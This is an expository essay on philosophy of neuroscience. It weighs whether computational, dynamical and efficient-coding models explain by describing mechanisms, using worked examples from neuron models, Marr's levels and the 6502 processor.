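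Levy has the stronger argument about the spike, because the model can be used to answer what-if questions about it. For example, reducing the sodium outside the cell lowers V_Na and weakens the inward current, so the spike gets smaller and eventually fails. Craver is right about the changes in conductance, since nobody could have worked out from m³h what would happen if the ball came off its chain. He also grants that the equations, together with what Hodgkin and Huxley knew about membranes, partially explained the spike. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which phenomenon the model is supposed to explain. The rest is about whether leaving out the structure of the channels was a gap or a sensible simplification. For the spike it was mostly a sensible simplification, since the single-channel recordings supported the explanation without showing that structure.

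### Visual cells and moving fingers

The difference-of-Gaussians model describes how certain cells in the retina and thalamus respond to light. Such a cell responds to light in a small patch of the visual field. In one common type, light in the centre of the patch excites the cell and light in the surrounding ring inhibits it. The model represents each influence as a Gaussian, or bell curve, and subtracts the wider curve from the narrower one. The effect of light at distance r from the centre is:

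w(r) = (A_c/πr_c²) exp(−r²/r_c²) − (A_s/πr_s²) exp(−r²/r_s²)

A_c and A_s are the total strengths of the centre and the surround, and r_c and r_s their widths. Adding up w(r) over a round spot of light with radius R gives the response:

A_c[1 − exp(−R²/r_c²)] − A_s[1 − exp(−R²/r_s²)]

With invented values of 100 and 80 for the strengths and 1 and 3 for the widths, the model gives these responses:

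| Radius of the spot | Excitation | Inhibition | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 | 8 | 55 |
| 2 | 98 | 29 | 69 |
| 3 | 100 | 51 | 49 |
| 6 | 100 | 79 | 21 |

The cell responds best to a medium-sized spot, because a larger one adds inhibition and hardly any excitation. The formula summarizes this behaviour well and can predict responses to new patterns. Kaplan and Craver consider the formula by itself a phenomenal model, because it doesn't connect the two curves to anything in the retina.

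The minus sign in the formula doesn't specify where the subtraction happens. The cell might receive excitation and inhibition separately and combine them, or other cells might do the subtraction earlier and pass on the result. Both arrangements could produce the responses in the table. Blocking the inhibitory synapses on the cell itself would remove the surround in the first arrangement but not in the second. A model that assigned each curve to a pathway and located the subtraction would have to correctly predict the effect of this block, and could then begin to explain the cell's preference.

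The Haken-Kelso-Bunz model, published in 1985, concerns how people move both index fingers in rhythm. Scott Kelso asked people to move them from side to side in time with a metronome, either in phase (both pointing inwards, then both outwards) or out of phase (both pointing left, then both right). As the metronome sped up, people who had started out of phase switched involuntarily to moving in phase.

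The model describes the fingers with one variable, φ, the difference between their positions in the cycle of movement. It is 0 for in-phase movement and π, or half a cycle, for out-of-phase movement. Povich gives the equation as:

dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

The ratio b/a gets smaller as the fingers move faster. To find where the pattern switches, suppose the fingers are out of phase apart from a small error ε, so that φ = π + ε. For small ε, sin φ is about −ε and sin 2φ is about 2ε, so the equation becomes:

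dε/dt = (a − 4b)ε

If b/a is greater than 1/4, the bracket is negative, so the error shrinks and the fingers stay out of phase. Below 1/4 the bracket is positive, and even a tiny error grows until the fingers move in phase. The same calculation near φ = 0 gives dε/dt = −(a + 4b)ε. Because a and b are positive, this error always shrinks, so in-phase movement is stable at every speed. The equation therefore implies that someone who has switched to moving in phase will keep doing so when the metronome slows down again.

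In the model, φ is a feature of the movement being explained, and a and b do not stand for any muscle, nerve or region of the brain, so Kaplan and Craver conclude that the model meets neither clause of 3M. Some researchers who use such models reply that an explanation doesn't need to describe parts. Even on the mechanists' view, the model can contribute to an etiological explanation, since the faster metronome is why a particular person's fingers switched. But it doesn't describe how the nervous system makes fast out-of-phase movement unstable.

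### Does more detail make a better explanation?

Philosophers disagree about whether adding detail to a model of a mechanism makes it a better explanation. Kaplan (2011), in *Explanation and description in computational neuroscience*, argued that computational models explain "to the extent that they describe the mechanisms" behind a phenomenon. He also considered it very plausible that a more accurate and detailed model explains better, other things being equal. Critics including Robert Batterman, Collin Rice and Mazviita Chirimuuta objected that scientists often improve an explanation by leaving things out. Hodgkin and Huxley's model, as Levy reads it, is an example, because its sum over channels works for channels of many shapes.

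Craver and Kaplan replied in 2020 that they had never meant that more detail is always better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of their reply, 3M requires only that a constitutive explanation include some details of the mechanism. A complete description would contain all the relevant details and no irrelevant ones, but a model can explain even if it falls far short of that. Craver had already written in 2006 that a description that included everything would be "utterly unilluminating to human beings". Kaplan's earlier wording had invited the criticism, though, because a description can be "accurate and detailed" without being relevant.

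Which details are relevant depends on the question. The adder's even and odd columns arrange their gates differently. This difference is irrelevant to why 15 + 1 makes 16, but it becomes relevant if a wire is stuck at a low voltage, because a low voltage means a carry in some columns and no carry in others. The temperature of the silicon is also irrelevant until the chip gets so hot that the carry arrives late.

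It is still unclear how much low-level detail an explanation should include. The chemistry of the silicon makes a difference to the sum, because a chip made of the wrong material couldn't add at all. If that is enough to make the chemistry relevant, a complete explanation of 15 + 1 would have to include a good deal of physics. Woodward (2009), in *Causation in Biology*, discusses proportionality, which can help here. A description of a cause is proportional when changes in the cause correspond to changes in the effect. Changing a wire from 4.1 to 4.3 volts doesn't affect the sum, but changing it from high to low does. "High" is therefore a better description of the cause than "4.1 volts", although it is less detailed.

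At least some of the encyclopedia entry's authors also think that researchers, often in the name of mechanism, use the latest tools to collect ever more detailed data that is often irrelevant. The simulated 6502 produces plenty of such data.

### Applying the criteria to the chip

Jonas and Kording's lesions pass Woodward's test, because forcing a transistor on can change whether a game starts. But they don't show what the transistor contributes when it works normally.

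Bassett and Bertolero (2019), in *On the nature of explanations offered by network science*, make the same point with a dirt bike. Breaking the chain stops the rear wheel, but that doesn't show that the chain generates the force. They recommend combining lesions with correlations, such as the one between chain speed and wheel speed. On the chip, this combination could still mislead. A transistor in the adder might be most active while Space Invaders draws bright pixels, and forcing it on might stop the game. Together, the two results would seem to show that the transistor controls brightness. Bassett and Bertolero add that lesions are most valuable for testing a mechanism that someone has already proposed, and nobody had proposed one here.

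Woodward's idea of causal specificity helps describe what the lesions leave out. A cause is specific in one sense when it has few effects other than the one in question, and in another when many different settings of the cause produce many different results, as with the tuning dial of a radio. The on-off switch also affects what you hear, but it can't select a station. *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction* (Calcott, 2017) applies this idea to the development of the body, where the presence of a single protein can trigger the growth of an entire body part. Biologists call such a protein permissive rather than instructive.

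The second sense can be measured in bits. Suppose the accumulator contains 15 and an experimenter adds a randomly chosen byte. Each of the byte's 256 possible values gives a different result in the accumulator, so the byte determines 8 bits of the outcome. An experiment that only compares whether a game starts with and without a lesion can establish at most 1 bit.

The supposed Donkey Kong transistors look specific only in the first sense, and only because Jonas and Kording tested just three games. In the second sense, the program is the specific cause of which game appears. Changing its bytes can replace Donkey Kong with Space Invaders, Pitfall or a spreadsheet on an undamaged chip. Lesioning transistors one by one could not have revealed this, because the program stayed the same within each game.

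However, specificity does not determine what a part contributes. The carry into column 4 has only two settings, so for any given pair of numbers it can provide at most 1 bit of information about the sum, the same maximum as switching the power on or off. Unlike switching the power, changing the carry always changes the sum by 16 (allowing for overflow), because of its place in the adder. The engineer's formula, sum = A xor B xor carry-in, gives this dependence for a single column, and its variables correspond to signals on the chip, so it meets both clauses of 3M.

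Most of the chip study's other results fall short of that. In the Granger analysis, "the registers affect the accumulator" is only a sketch, because "affect" is a filler that could stand for copying, adding or anything else a program might do. Two of the six signals found by dimensionality reduction matched the phases of the clock, so they partly satisfy clause (a). But the method fails clause (b), because its weighted sums don't correspond to how transistors influence one another.

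The simulator meets 3M better than any of these analyses. It has a variable for every transistor and every wire, and its rules correspond to how they affect one another. But by Craver and Kaplan's later standard, it is a poor explanation of any one phenomenon, because it includes every part of the chip, relevant or not. To explain why the chip gets 16 from 15 + 1, someone would have to remove most of the simulator's detail, and they would need to know that the chip was adding to choose what to keep.

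## Can a model explain without describing the parts?

Egan argues in *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms* that knowing what a system computes, for example that the 6502 is adding, can explain something even before anyone has found the circuit. Other philosophers make similar claims about equations that track a neuron's activity over time, or about models that show why a way of processing signals is efficient. The variables in these models often don't correspond to any part of the brain. If these models explain anything, a model can explain without meeting the 3M requirement.

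### Naming the function

Egan calls an explanation function-theoretic if it specifies the mathematical function that a system computes and shows how computing it helps the organism in its normal surroundings. One of her examples is Shimon Ullman's 1979 theory of how people see the shape of a moving object. Ullman proposed that the visual system takes three views of four points on the object and calculates the one rigid arrangement that fits all three. This gives the right shape only because most objects stay rigid as they move. The theory explains people's usual success, and their errors with objects that bend, even though researchers know very little about the neurons involved.

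The surroundings matter for the chip too. Adding 1 to a character's position moves it to the right because the game numbers positions from the left. If the game numbered them from the right, the same addition would move the character left.

Egan also defines computing addition. A physical system does so if its states can be matched with numbers so that the states for n and m always cause the state for n + m. Whether a result is a correct sum depends on the matching. The 6502 has a decimal mode, in which each half of a byte stands for one decimal digit. In this mode, adding 00000001 to 00001001 gives 00010000. This is 1 + 9 = 16 if the bytes are read as ordinary binary numbers, but 1 + 9 = 10 if they are read as pairs of decimal digits.

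Suppose researchers had established that the chip adds, but had never seen its circuit. They could predict the result for all 65,536 pairs of bytes. But if someone asked why the chip gives 16 for 15 and 1, "because it adds" would only place that result in a general pattern, like the tenant's correct rule for the stair lamp. The fact that the chip adds explains much more about the game. The character moves a step to the right because the chip adds 1 to the character's position, and we can understand this without knowing about carries. Mechanists can accept this explanation because the chip is a component of the console and adding is what it does.

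Egan also has an argument about mistakes. If the carry from column 3 is stuck at 0, the chip gives 0 for 15 + 1. Its voltages still obey the laws of physics, and the answer is wrong only because the chip is supposed to add. Similarly, Egan thinks, a hand can miss a cup because the brain miscalculated the path to it, and a purely physical description of the neurons would omit the miscalculation. Some mechanists account for mistakes by treating a purpose as part of what defines a mechanism. Fuentes (2023), in *Efficient Mechanisms*, takes this view and uses it to separate a laptop's function from by-products such as heat. Neither approach explains why the faulty chip is wrong by exactly 16, which depends on the carry.

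Critics might object that the function only describes behaviour mathematically. Egan replies that the planets' motion fits Kepler's laws but the planets don't compute those laws, whereas function-theoretic models describe systems as producing their behaviour by computing. Her definition of computing doesn't establish this difference by itself, because somebody could match the planets' positions with numbers too. The difference is that seeing and reaching, unlike orbiting, are things an organism can succeed or fail at. By contrast, Andrew Richmond thinks the value of computational explanations lies in the clear models they help scientists build, rather than in the claim that the brain is a computer.

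Another worry is that a function computed by very different systems is too general to explain much. Lawrence Shapiro argued that if the things a general term covers have little in common physically, whatever is true of them all will be "numbingly dull", such as the fact that mousetraps catch mice. Egan answers that a pocket calculator and a brain can both add, probably by different methods, and that knowing that they add lets us specify their results for an enormous range of numbers.

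Her most detailed case against 3M comes from eye movements. People can hold their eyes still for twenty seconds or more in complete darkness, so the brain must somehow store the eyes' position. In Sebastian Seung's model, a network in the brainstem receives brief signals about the eyes' velocity, v, and adds them up to get the position, x:

x(t) = x(0) + ∫₀ᵗ v(s) ds

For example, a movement at 200 degrees per second that lasts a twentieth of a second changes x by 10 degrees, and x keeps its new value until the next movement. No neuron or group of neurons smaller than the whole network represents x. Since a network is not one of its own components, Egan concludes that x does not correspond to any component and that the model fails 3M.

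This conclusion depends on where we draw the system's boundary. A second network uses x to adjust the eye muscles. In the larger system that keeps the eyes still, the first network is a component and x is one of its properties, so the model can meet 3M as part of an explanation of steady gaze. Egan is right that it doesn't meet 3M as an explanation of how the first network adds up velocities.

Egan also accepts that a full explanation of a cognitive capacity must include the neural mechanism. According to *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), the philosopher Marcin Miłkowski similarly holds that no purely computational explanation can be complete. But Egan argues that an incomplete explanation can still explain something, as "somebody lit it" partly explains a forest fire.

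### Is an accurate dynamical model enough?

A dynamical model, such as the Haken-Kelso-Bunz model of moving fingers, consists of equations for how a system's state changes over time. In 2008 Anthony Chemero and Michael Silberstein claimed more for such models than Egan does for hers, holding that a model explains if it accurately describes what people have observed and predicts what would have happened in different circumstances. Three years later Chemero, Nigel Stepp and Michael Turvey compared dynamical explanations to covering-law explanations, because both show that someone could have predicted the phenomenon from local conditions and general principles.

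That comparison is open to the objections that Hempel faced. *In Defense of Dynamical Explanation* (Nolen, 2013) recounts how Kaplan and Craver used the barometer and the flagpole against dynamical models. They also pointed out that irrelevant details spoil an explanation without harming a prediction. Nolen finds the comparison with the barometer strained, because the barometer is a simple everyday correlation, whereas scientists may fit a complex model to one set of data and then test it on another. But the sailors' rule for the tides also kept passing tests on new cases without explaining the tides.

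Much depends on what "different circumstances" means. A barometer helps to predict the weather on days with different readings, but not when someone tampers with the reading. We could require a model to predict the results of interventions like this one. The barometer would fail, and any model that passed would contain causal information, so accurate prediction would not be the only reason it counted as an explanation. The Haken-Kelso-Bunz model would pass for at least one intervention, since it correctly predicts that speeding up the metronome makes people's fingers switch.

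By Chemero and Silberstein's standard, a table of the sums of all 65,536 pairs of bytes would also explain the chip's addition, because it correctly predicts what the chip would do if someone changed the inputs. Yet, like the table for the stair lamp, it does not help predict the effect of a damaged wire. A defender could reasonably reply that faults are a separate phenomenon, but would then be conceding that a model can be perfectly accurate about the chip's normal behaviour without explaining how the chip produces it.

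Gervais (2015), in *Mechanistic and non-mechanistic varieties of dynamical models in cognitive science*, agrees that predictive success is not enough for explanation, and neither is answering questions about other circumstances or covering many phenomena with one model. He defends dynamical models by arguing that they can provide understanding. He also argues that researchers can make a dynamical model mechanistic by adding claims about the parts. For the model of moving fingers, they would have to connect a and b to something in the nervous system.

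### One equation for many neurons

In *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, Ross (2015) thinks that defenders of dynamical models weakened their case by relying on predictive success. Her example is a pattern of firing that Alan Hodgkin described in 1948 after injecting currents into crab neurons. Class I neurons begin to fire at a very low rate and speed up smoothly as the current increases. Class II neurons start at a higher rate, which then changes little, and class III neurons don't keep firing.

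Researchers have since found class I firing in the rat hippocampus, crustacean motor neurons and most neurons of the mammalian cortex. These cells are physically very diverse. Potassium channels alone come in more than 100 molecularly distinct types, and a single neuron typically has over a dozen types of ion channel. Ross asks why such different neurons fire in the same way.

The answer begins with detailed models of individual neurons, of the kind that Hodgkin and Huxley built. Mathematicians simplify these models in steps:

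1. They group the variables by speed and effect. Apart from the voltage, a class I model has excitation variables, which help to start a spike, and recovery variables, which help to end it.
2. Excitation is often much faster than recovery, so they replace it with the value it quickly approaches. This leaves two variables, voltage and recovery, and the neuron's state becomes a point on a plane.
3. They examine how the possible movements of this point change as the current increases. At low currents, a closed loop on the plane contains two points where the state can stay put. One is the resting state and the other acts as a threshold. More current brings the two together until they merge and vanish. The state then keeps going round the loop, firing one spike per circuit. Mathematicians call this change a saddle-node on invariant circle bifurcation.
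4. They describe the state by its position on the loop alone. Bard Ermentrout and Nancy Kopell proved in 1986 that a continuous change of variable turns any model with this bifurcation into the same equation.

That equation is the canonical model of class I firing:

dθ/dt = (1 − cos θ) + (1 + cos θ) r

Here θ is the position on the loop, measured as an angle, r represents the input current, and t is time on a suitable scale. The neuron spikes when θ reaches π. If r is negative, θ settles at the resting state. If r is positive, θ keeps increasing, but slowly near 0, where the right-hand side is only 2r. Substituting x = tan(θ/2) gives dx/dt = x² + r, and x takes a time of π/√r to go from −∞ to ∞, which is one full circuit. The firing rate is therefore √r/π. It rises smoothly from zero as the current increases, as Hodgkin observed, and doubles when r quadruples.

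Ross concedes that the equation alone might only describe this behaviour. She thinks the explanation comes from the equation together with the steps that lead to it, because those steps show that the differences between the neurons don't affect the pattern. She argues that the model fails 3M, since θ stands for the behaviour of the whole neuron and r for an input from outside.

She compares the case with what the philosopher Robert Batterman calls minimal model explanations. Batterman distinguishes between asking why something happens in one system and asking why it happens in many different ones. His main examples are physically different materials that behave alike near certain phase transitions. Physicists explain this similarity by repeatedly simplifying their models of the materials, in ways that preserve the behaviour, until the models converge. A minimal model is a very simple member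 of the resulting group. Scientists can use it to study the others because physicists have shown mathematically that they share the behaviour.

Kaplan and Craver had written that finding the same pattern elsewhere "does nothing to explain" the original phenomenon and merely points to more phenomena that need explaining. Ross replies that here the shared pattern is the phenomenon to be explained. This is a good reply, because a description of the channels in one crab neuron can't explain why a rat neuron with other channels fires in the same way.

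However, the theorem applies only to neurons that have the bifurcation. It shows why these neurons all fire alike near the point where firing begins, but not why neurons with such different channels all have the bifurcation. To find out, researchers would have to examine how the currents through those channels balance near the threshold. They also need the detailed models before they can derive the reduced one, so the explanation depends on knowledge of the parts even if none of it appears in the final equation.

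The 6502's adder allows a similar reduction. Its odd columns take in an ordinary carry, c, and its even columns take in an inverted one, c′. Substituting c = 1 − c′ turns the formula for the even columns into the formula for the odd ones. This explains why the two arrangements of gates give the same sums. A diagram of either column alone would not explain that. But the shared formula also meets 3M, because its variables correspond to signals on wires. A model can therefore leave out the differences between two mechanisms and still describe the mechanism.

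### Normalization and efficient coding

Mazviita Chirimuuta argued in 2014 that some models explain by showing that a computation is an efficient way to handle information. Her main example is divisive normalization, in which the combined activity of a group of neurons reduces the response of each one. David Heeger proposed it in 1992 for the primary visual cortex, where it accounts for a puzzling observation. A neuron that responds strongly to a vertical bar responds less when a horizontal bar crosses it, even though the input that excites the neuron stays the same. In Heeger's model the response of neuron i is:

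R_i = E_i / (σ² + Σ_j E_j)

E_i is the excitation that neuron i receives, the sum covers every neuron in the group, and σ² is a constant that determines how soon the response levels off. Suppose the group has only two neurons, V, which prefers vertical bars, and H, which prefers horizontal ones. With σ² = 50 and invented values for the excitation, the model gives these responses:

| Stimulus | Excitation of V | Excitation of H | Response of V | Response of H |
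|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical bar | 100 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Vertical and horizontal bars | 100 | 100 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Faint tilted bar | 100 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Bright tilted bar | 1,000 | 500 | 0.65 | 0.32 |

Adding the horizontal bar lowers V's response from 0.67 to 0.40, as in the experiments. For the tilted bars, normalization preserves information about the tilt when brightness changes. The brighter bar produces ten times as much excitation, but the responses change little, and V's stays twice as large as H's. Without normalization, a bright enough bar would drive both neurons to their maximum firing rate, so their responses would be equal and would no longer indicate the tilt.

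In 1994 Matteo Carandini and Heeger suggested a mechanism in which inhibitory synapses make the neuron's membrane leakier. If they were right, blocking that inhibition should have abolished the effect of the second bar, but it didn't. Researchers kept using the equation, and by 2012 they had applied it to the retina, the auditory cortex, visual attention and the sense of smell in invertebrates. The evidence suggested that different mechanisms were involved in different systems. Carandini and Heeger now called normalization a canonical neural computation, meaning a standard operation found in many circuits.

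Chirimuuta concluded that what normalization achieves must explain why it is so widespread, because the circuits that perform it share no single mechanism. Its benefits include keeping a neuron's preferences stable and reducing redundancy. Neighbouring parts of a natural scene tend to be alike, so neurons that respond to them send overlapping signals. In 2001 Odelia Schwartz and Eero Simoncelli showed in simulations that normalization can make these signals more independent of one another.

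She made a similar case for the Gabor function, a patch of stripes that fades towards its edges, which neuroscientists use to describe what cells in the primary visual cortex respond to. The patch's spread in position, Δx, and the spread in the frequency of its stripes, Δf, obey Δx Δf ≥ 1/(4π). A smaller patch therefore gives more precise information about where something is but less precise information about the spacing of its stripes. The Gabor function, in its full mathematical form, reaches this limit, so it offers the best possible compromise between the two. This explanation doesn't refer to the cell's inputs or circuitry, but it can still be used to answer a what-if question, since it implies that cells with no need for information about spacing would respond to patches of a different shape.

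In *Neural Computation, Multiple Realizability, and the Prospects for Mechanistic Explanation*, Kaplan rejects Chirimuuta's conclusion. He argues that models of the underlying mechanisms keep their explanatory value even when the mechanisms vary. Petrol and electric cars, for instance, have different engines, and we explain how each car moves by describing its engine. Kaplan's argument is right about any single circuit, but it doesn't explain why so many circuits normalize.

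Fuentes cites a stronger objection from Abel Wajnerman Paz, who argued in 2017 that we can't tell whether a system works optimally unless we know how it works. For example, a circuit that normalizes might use more energy than it saves. Fuentes would combine the two kinds of explanation, using the mechanism to explain how a system performs its function and efficiency to explain why it does so that way.

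The chip's overflow circuit supports Wajnerman Paz's objection. The circuit saves transistors by reusing existing signals, which is a plausible reason for the design, but nobody could know about the saving without tracing the circuit and counting the transistors. The objection is weaker when a benefit follows from the equation alone. For example, V's response stays twice as large as H's in any circuit that obeys the equation.

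Like other answers to "why", an efficient-coding explanation also needs some process that favoured the benefit. Chirimuuta left the details of that process to other research, but there is some evidence of one. Martin Wainwright and colleagues showed in 2001 that the best way for early visual neurons to reduce redundancy depends on the statistics of the images they receive, and that short-term adaptation can adjust how the neurons do this. This kind of explanation cites a cause in the neurons' past. According to The Transmitter's *Beyond Newtonian causation in neuroscience*, Kevin Mitchell and Henry Potter want neuroscientists to recognize historical causes alongside mechanistic ones.

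### Which of these explanations are causal?

Brun, Konsman and Polger (2024), in *How do Computational Models in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences Explain?*, compare several accounts of computational explanation with the standards for causal explanation. They point out that whether an explanation is causal matters in practice. If the best causal model of a disease includes some cause, we have reason to think that the cause exists and that doctors might intervene on it. An explanation that isn't causal may give no such guidance.

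Most of the accounts examined do well. Gualtiero Piccinini defines a computing system as a mechanism whose function is to manipulate variables according to a rule, whatever the variables are physically made of. He therefore counts computational explanation as a kind of mechanistic explanation. Brun and colleagues read Ross's later work as describing circuits and pathways that are causal even if they leave out the biophysical detail she expects of a mechanism. The explanations Chirimuuta described in 2014 answer what-if questions, so they qualify under a slightly looser standard, by which anything the phenomenon depends on can help explain it.

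Explanations by mathematical limits or optimal forms don't fit as easily. The standard example is the honeycomb, whose hexagonal cells divide an area into equal parts with less wax than any other shape would need. By 2018 Chirimuuta regarded some efficient-coding explanations as similarly non-causal. In a later book, Ross also classes minimal-model and efficiency explanations as non-causal and mathematical. Brun and colleagues caution that such explanations often idealize heavily, and that we can't assume that saving energy is why neurons compute as they do.

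The 6502 is subject to a simple mathematical limit. Two bytes can add up to as much as 510, but a byte has only 256 possible values, so no 8-bit register can hold a different value for every possible sum, whatever the gates are like. This explains why the designers could not have avoided the problem by improving the adder. A complete description of the actual gates would not make that obvious. But the limit doesn't explain how the chip handles sums that don't fit in a byte, and to explain that we have to mention the carry flag.

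Hochstein argues in *Mechanistic Mayhem* that disputes like these arise partly because philosophers conflate questions about mechanisms, representations of mechanisms and mechanistic explanation. In Ross's example, a class I neuron is a mechanism, but the canonical equation doesn't represent it as one, and whether the reduction explains anything is a further question. Nolen likewise distinguishes a model of a mechanism from a mechanistic model.

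*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects computational claims with causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model is faithful to a more detailed system. The test is roughly that an intervention on the detailed system must have the effect that the simple model predicts for the corresponding change. Suppose a program on the 6502 calculates (a + b) + c, and the simple model has a variable for a + b that is meant to match the accumulator's contents after the first addition. With inputs 5, 2 and 2, the program gives 9. An experimenter could run it again, pause it after the first addition, and replace the accumulator's contents with 16, taken from a run that began with 15 + 1. If the accumulator holds a + b at that point, the program should now give 18. A table of the correct answer for every a, b and c would predict the result of every undisturbed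 run, but it has no entry for this experiment.

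## Do the levels of a brain match the levels of a processor?

Engineers say that an adder is at a higher level than a transistor, meaning that the transistor is part of the adder. They also say that "adds two bytes" is a higher-level description than a list of voltages, although both describe the same piece of silicon. Neuroscientists also use "level" in both ways. Craver, in *Levels*, suggests three questions for telling these uses apart: what someone is ranking, what puts one item above another, and what puts two items at the same level.

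### Parts within parts

Craver's own account is about levels of mechanism. One item is at a lower level than another if it is a working component of it, meaning a part whose activity contributes to what the whole does. His main example is a rat learning to run through a maze. The hippocampus contributes by forming a map of the maze. To do this, it relies partly on long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in the strength of synapses, which in turn involves receptors that open when a chemical signal reaches them. A game console also has parts within parts:

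| Console | Rat |
|---|---|
| The console moves a character to the right | The rat finds its way through a maze |
| The processor carries out an "add" instruction | The hippocampus forms a map of the maze |
| The adder adds two bytes | Synapses in the hippocampus get stronger |
| A transistor connects a wire to ground | A receptor at a synapse opens |

The table puts the synapse and the adder in the same row, but nothing about a synapse makes it the counterpart of an adder. The number of rows is also a choice, since a longer table could include one-bit adders and gates between the adder and the transistor.

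Craver holds that levels of mechanism are local, meaning that each set of levels belongs to one mechanism. The hippocampus is not at a higher or lower level than the kidney's filtering units, for example, because neither is a component of the other. Similar size doesn't put two things at the same level either. A transistor in the 6502's decoder may be as small as those in the adder, but it is not at a lower level than the adder, because it isn't part of the adder.

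Comparing neurons to transistors in this sense implies only that both are parts of circuits, which are parts of something larger. A neuron may still be far more complicated than a transistor and contain many mechanisms of its own.

### One system, three descriptions

David Marr, who studied vision at MIT, used "level" for different questions about the same system. For the adder, the questions and answers are:

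| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What does it compute, and why? | The sum of two bytes, for instance to move a character |
| By what algorithm? | Add the columns from right to left, passing on any carry |
| In what physical form? | Transistors that hold wires at high or low voltages |

All three answers describe the whole adder. A one-bit adder, which is one of its parts, can be described in the same three ways: it adds three bits, it does so by combining simple logical operations, and it consists of a few transistors. Moving from the whole adder to a one-bit adder is a step down in levels of mechanism, while moving from the whole adder's task to its algorithm is a step down in Marr's levels that keeps the whole adder as the subject.

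Each answer can change while others stay the same. A cheaper circuit could add two bytes with a single one-bit adder, using it eight times and storing the carry in between. The task would be the same, but the algorithm would process the columns one at a time. A child with a pencil can follow the 6502's algorithm in a different physical form. The task can also change while the circuit stays the same. Craver gives the example of subtracting logarithms, which amounts to division. If a program represents 8 and 16 by the exponents 3 and 4 (because 8 = 2³ and 16 = 2⁴), the adder's result of 7 stands for 2⁷, or 128, so the adder has helped to multiply 8 by 16.

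Marr's scheme originally had four levels. In *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, Marr and Poggio (1976) distinguished the nature of a computation, the algorithms that carry it out, the mechanisms an algorithm uses, and the hardware. In *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, Marr (1976) placed components such as transistors, neurons, diodes and synapses at the bottom, and mechanisms such as adders, multipliers and memories one level up.

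He illustrated the upper levels with the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its component frequencies. Mathematicians can define the transform without saying how to calculate it. An engineer with fast digital memory, adders and multipliers would use the fast Fourier transform, a sequence of arithmetic steps, whereas one with a laser and photographic plates would use an optical method that works in parallel. The problem determines the computation, and the algorithm depends on the computation and the available mechanisms.

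Poggio later recalled that he and Marr had started from his work with Werner Reichardt on the fly's visual system, which distinguished cells and circuits, algorithms, and behaviour. Marr insisted on replacing behaviour with computation. In his book *Vision* (1982), Marr reduced the four levels of the 1976 list to three by combining mechanisms and hardware into one level, physical implementation. This made the scheme more consistent, because all three levels are descriptions of one system. In the 1976 list, a transistor was below an adder because it is part of one, but an adder was below an algorithm because it helps carry the algorithm out.

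Marr wanted to keep the levels apart because researchers often looked for explanations at the wrong level. After-images, for example, come mainly from the biophysics of the eye, while the Necker cube, a line drawing that people can see in two ways, is ambiguous because of how the brain processes information. He complained that research on single cells and on perception described behaviour without explaining it, and that scientists neglected the top level, which he considered the most important.

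Marr's work with Poggio on depth perception illustrates his distinction between levels. To judge depth, the brain has to match each mark in the left eye's image with the same mark in the right eye's. Marr and Poggio derived two rules from facts about the world. Each mark has only one match, because a mark on a surface can't be in two places at once, and depth changes smoothly almost everywhere, because matter holds together. They designed a network of units that excite and inhibit one another until the network settles on matches that satisfy both rules. Marr left open whether the brain works like this or scans the images in some simpler way, so he had an account of the task but only a how-possibly model of the algorithm.

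### Fitting computation into a mechanism

A functional analysis breaks a capacity down into simpler ones without identifying the parts responsible. "Add the columns from right to left, passing on any carry" is a functional analysis of the 6502's adder. In 2011 Gualtiero Piccinini and Craver argued that functional analyses are mechanism sketches. On this view, psychologists who divide memory into storage and retrieval are offering an incomplete version of neuroscientists' explanations rather than a separate kind of explanation.

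In *Integrating computation into the mechanistic hierarchy in the cognitive and neural sciences*, Lotem Elber-Dorozko and Oron Shagrir point out that a mechanistic explanation goes from a whole to its parts, but the relation between a computation and its physical form is a mapping. On the chip, for example, the mapping pairs a high voltage with 1 and a low voltage with 0. The voltage is not a part of the 1, so describing the voltages doesn't take us down a level of mechanism.

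Elber-Dorozko and Shagrir considered two solutions. One is to include both computational and physical properties at every level, so that a column of the adder has a sum as well as voltages. This suits the idea that a computational account is a sketch with the physical properties left out. The other is to have two separate hierarchies, one of computations and one of physical parts, with mappings between them. They thought both solutions were compatible with research on how animals learn from rewards, but that scientists in that field don't treat their computational models as mere sketches.

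The 6502 gives some support to the second solution. The AND gate in Shirriff's diagram of the overflow circuit is part of the computation, but the chip has no separate component for it. A brain could likewise carry out a step of a computation without having a separate component for that step.

### Why a higher level can stand on its own

Programmers can ignore transistors most of the time. Whether neuroscientists can ignore molecules, or psychologists can ignore neurons, depends on how the brain is organized. The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon gave a general reason to expect complex systems to consist of fairly independent units. Povich and Craver, in *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence*, retell his parable of two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora. Tempus adds one part at a time to an unstable whole, which falls apart if someone interrupts her. Hora builds small stable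 units and combines them into larger ones, so if someone interrupts her, she loses only the unit she is working on.

Suppose a watch has 1,000 parts, Hora combines ten pieces at a time, and there is a 1 percent chance of an interruption each time either watchmaker adds a piece. The chance that Tempus completes a watch without an interruption is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. On average, she adds about 2.3 million pieces for each watch she finishes, while Hora adds about 1,200.

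Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its units are much stronger than those between them. Critics object that evolution doesn't assemble organisms piece by piece like watches. Povich and Craver reply that Simon's point is about stability, since damage to one unit of such a system tends not to spread to the others. Stability is a good reason to look for units in the brain, but it doesn't guarantee they exist. As Povich and Craver acknowledge, a regular network of simple nodes may have no intermediate level between the single node and the whole network.

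In a nearly decomposable system, some details can also stop mattering over time. Simon's example was a building with thick walls between its rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. Suppose temperature differences fade exponentially, with a time constant of 5 minutes between cubicles and 10 hours between rooms. After half an hour, less than 1 percent of the difference between neighbouring cubicles is left, but 95 percent of the difference between rooms remains. From then on, the average temperature of each room is enough to predict how heat will flow between the rooms, regardless of which cubicle started out warmest.

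Woodward has a general name for this, conditional irrelevance. Let E be an effect, X a set of higher-level variables that influence it, and Y the lower-level details. The details are conditionally irrelevant if, once an intervention has fixed X, any further change to Y that leaves X the same has no influence on E:

P(E | do(X = x), do(Y = y)) = P(E | do(X = x))

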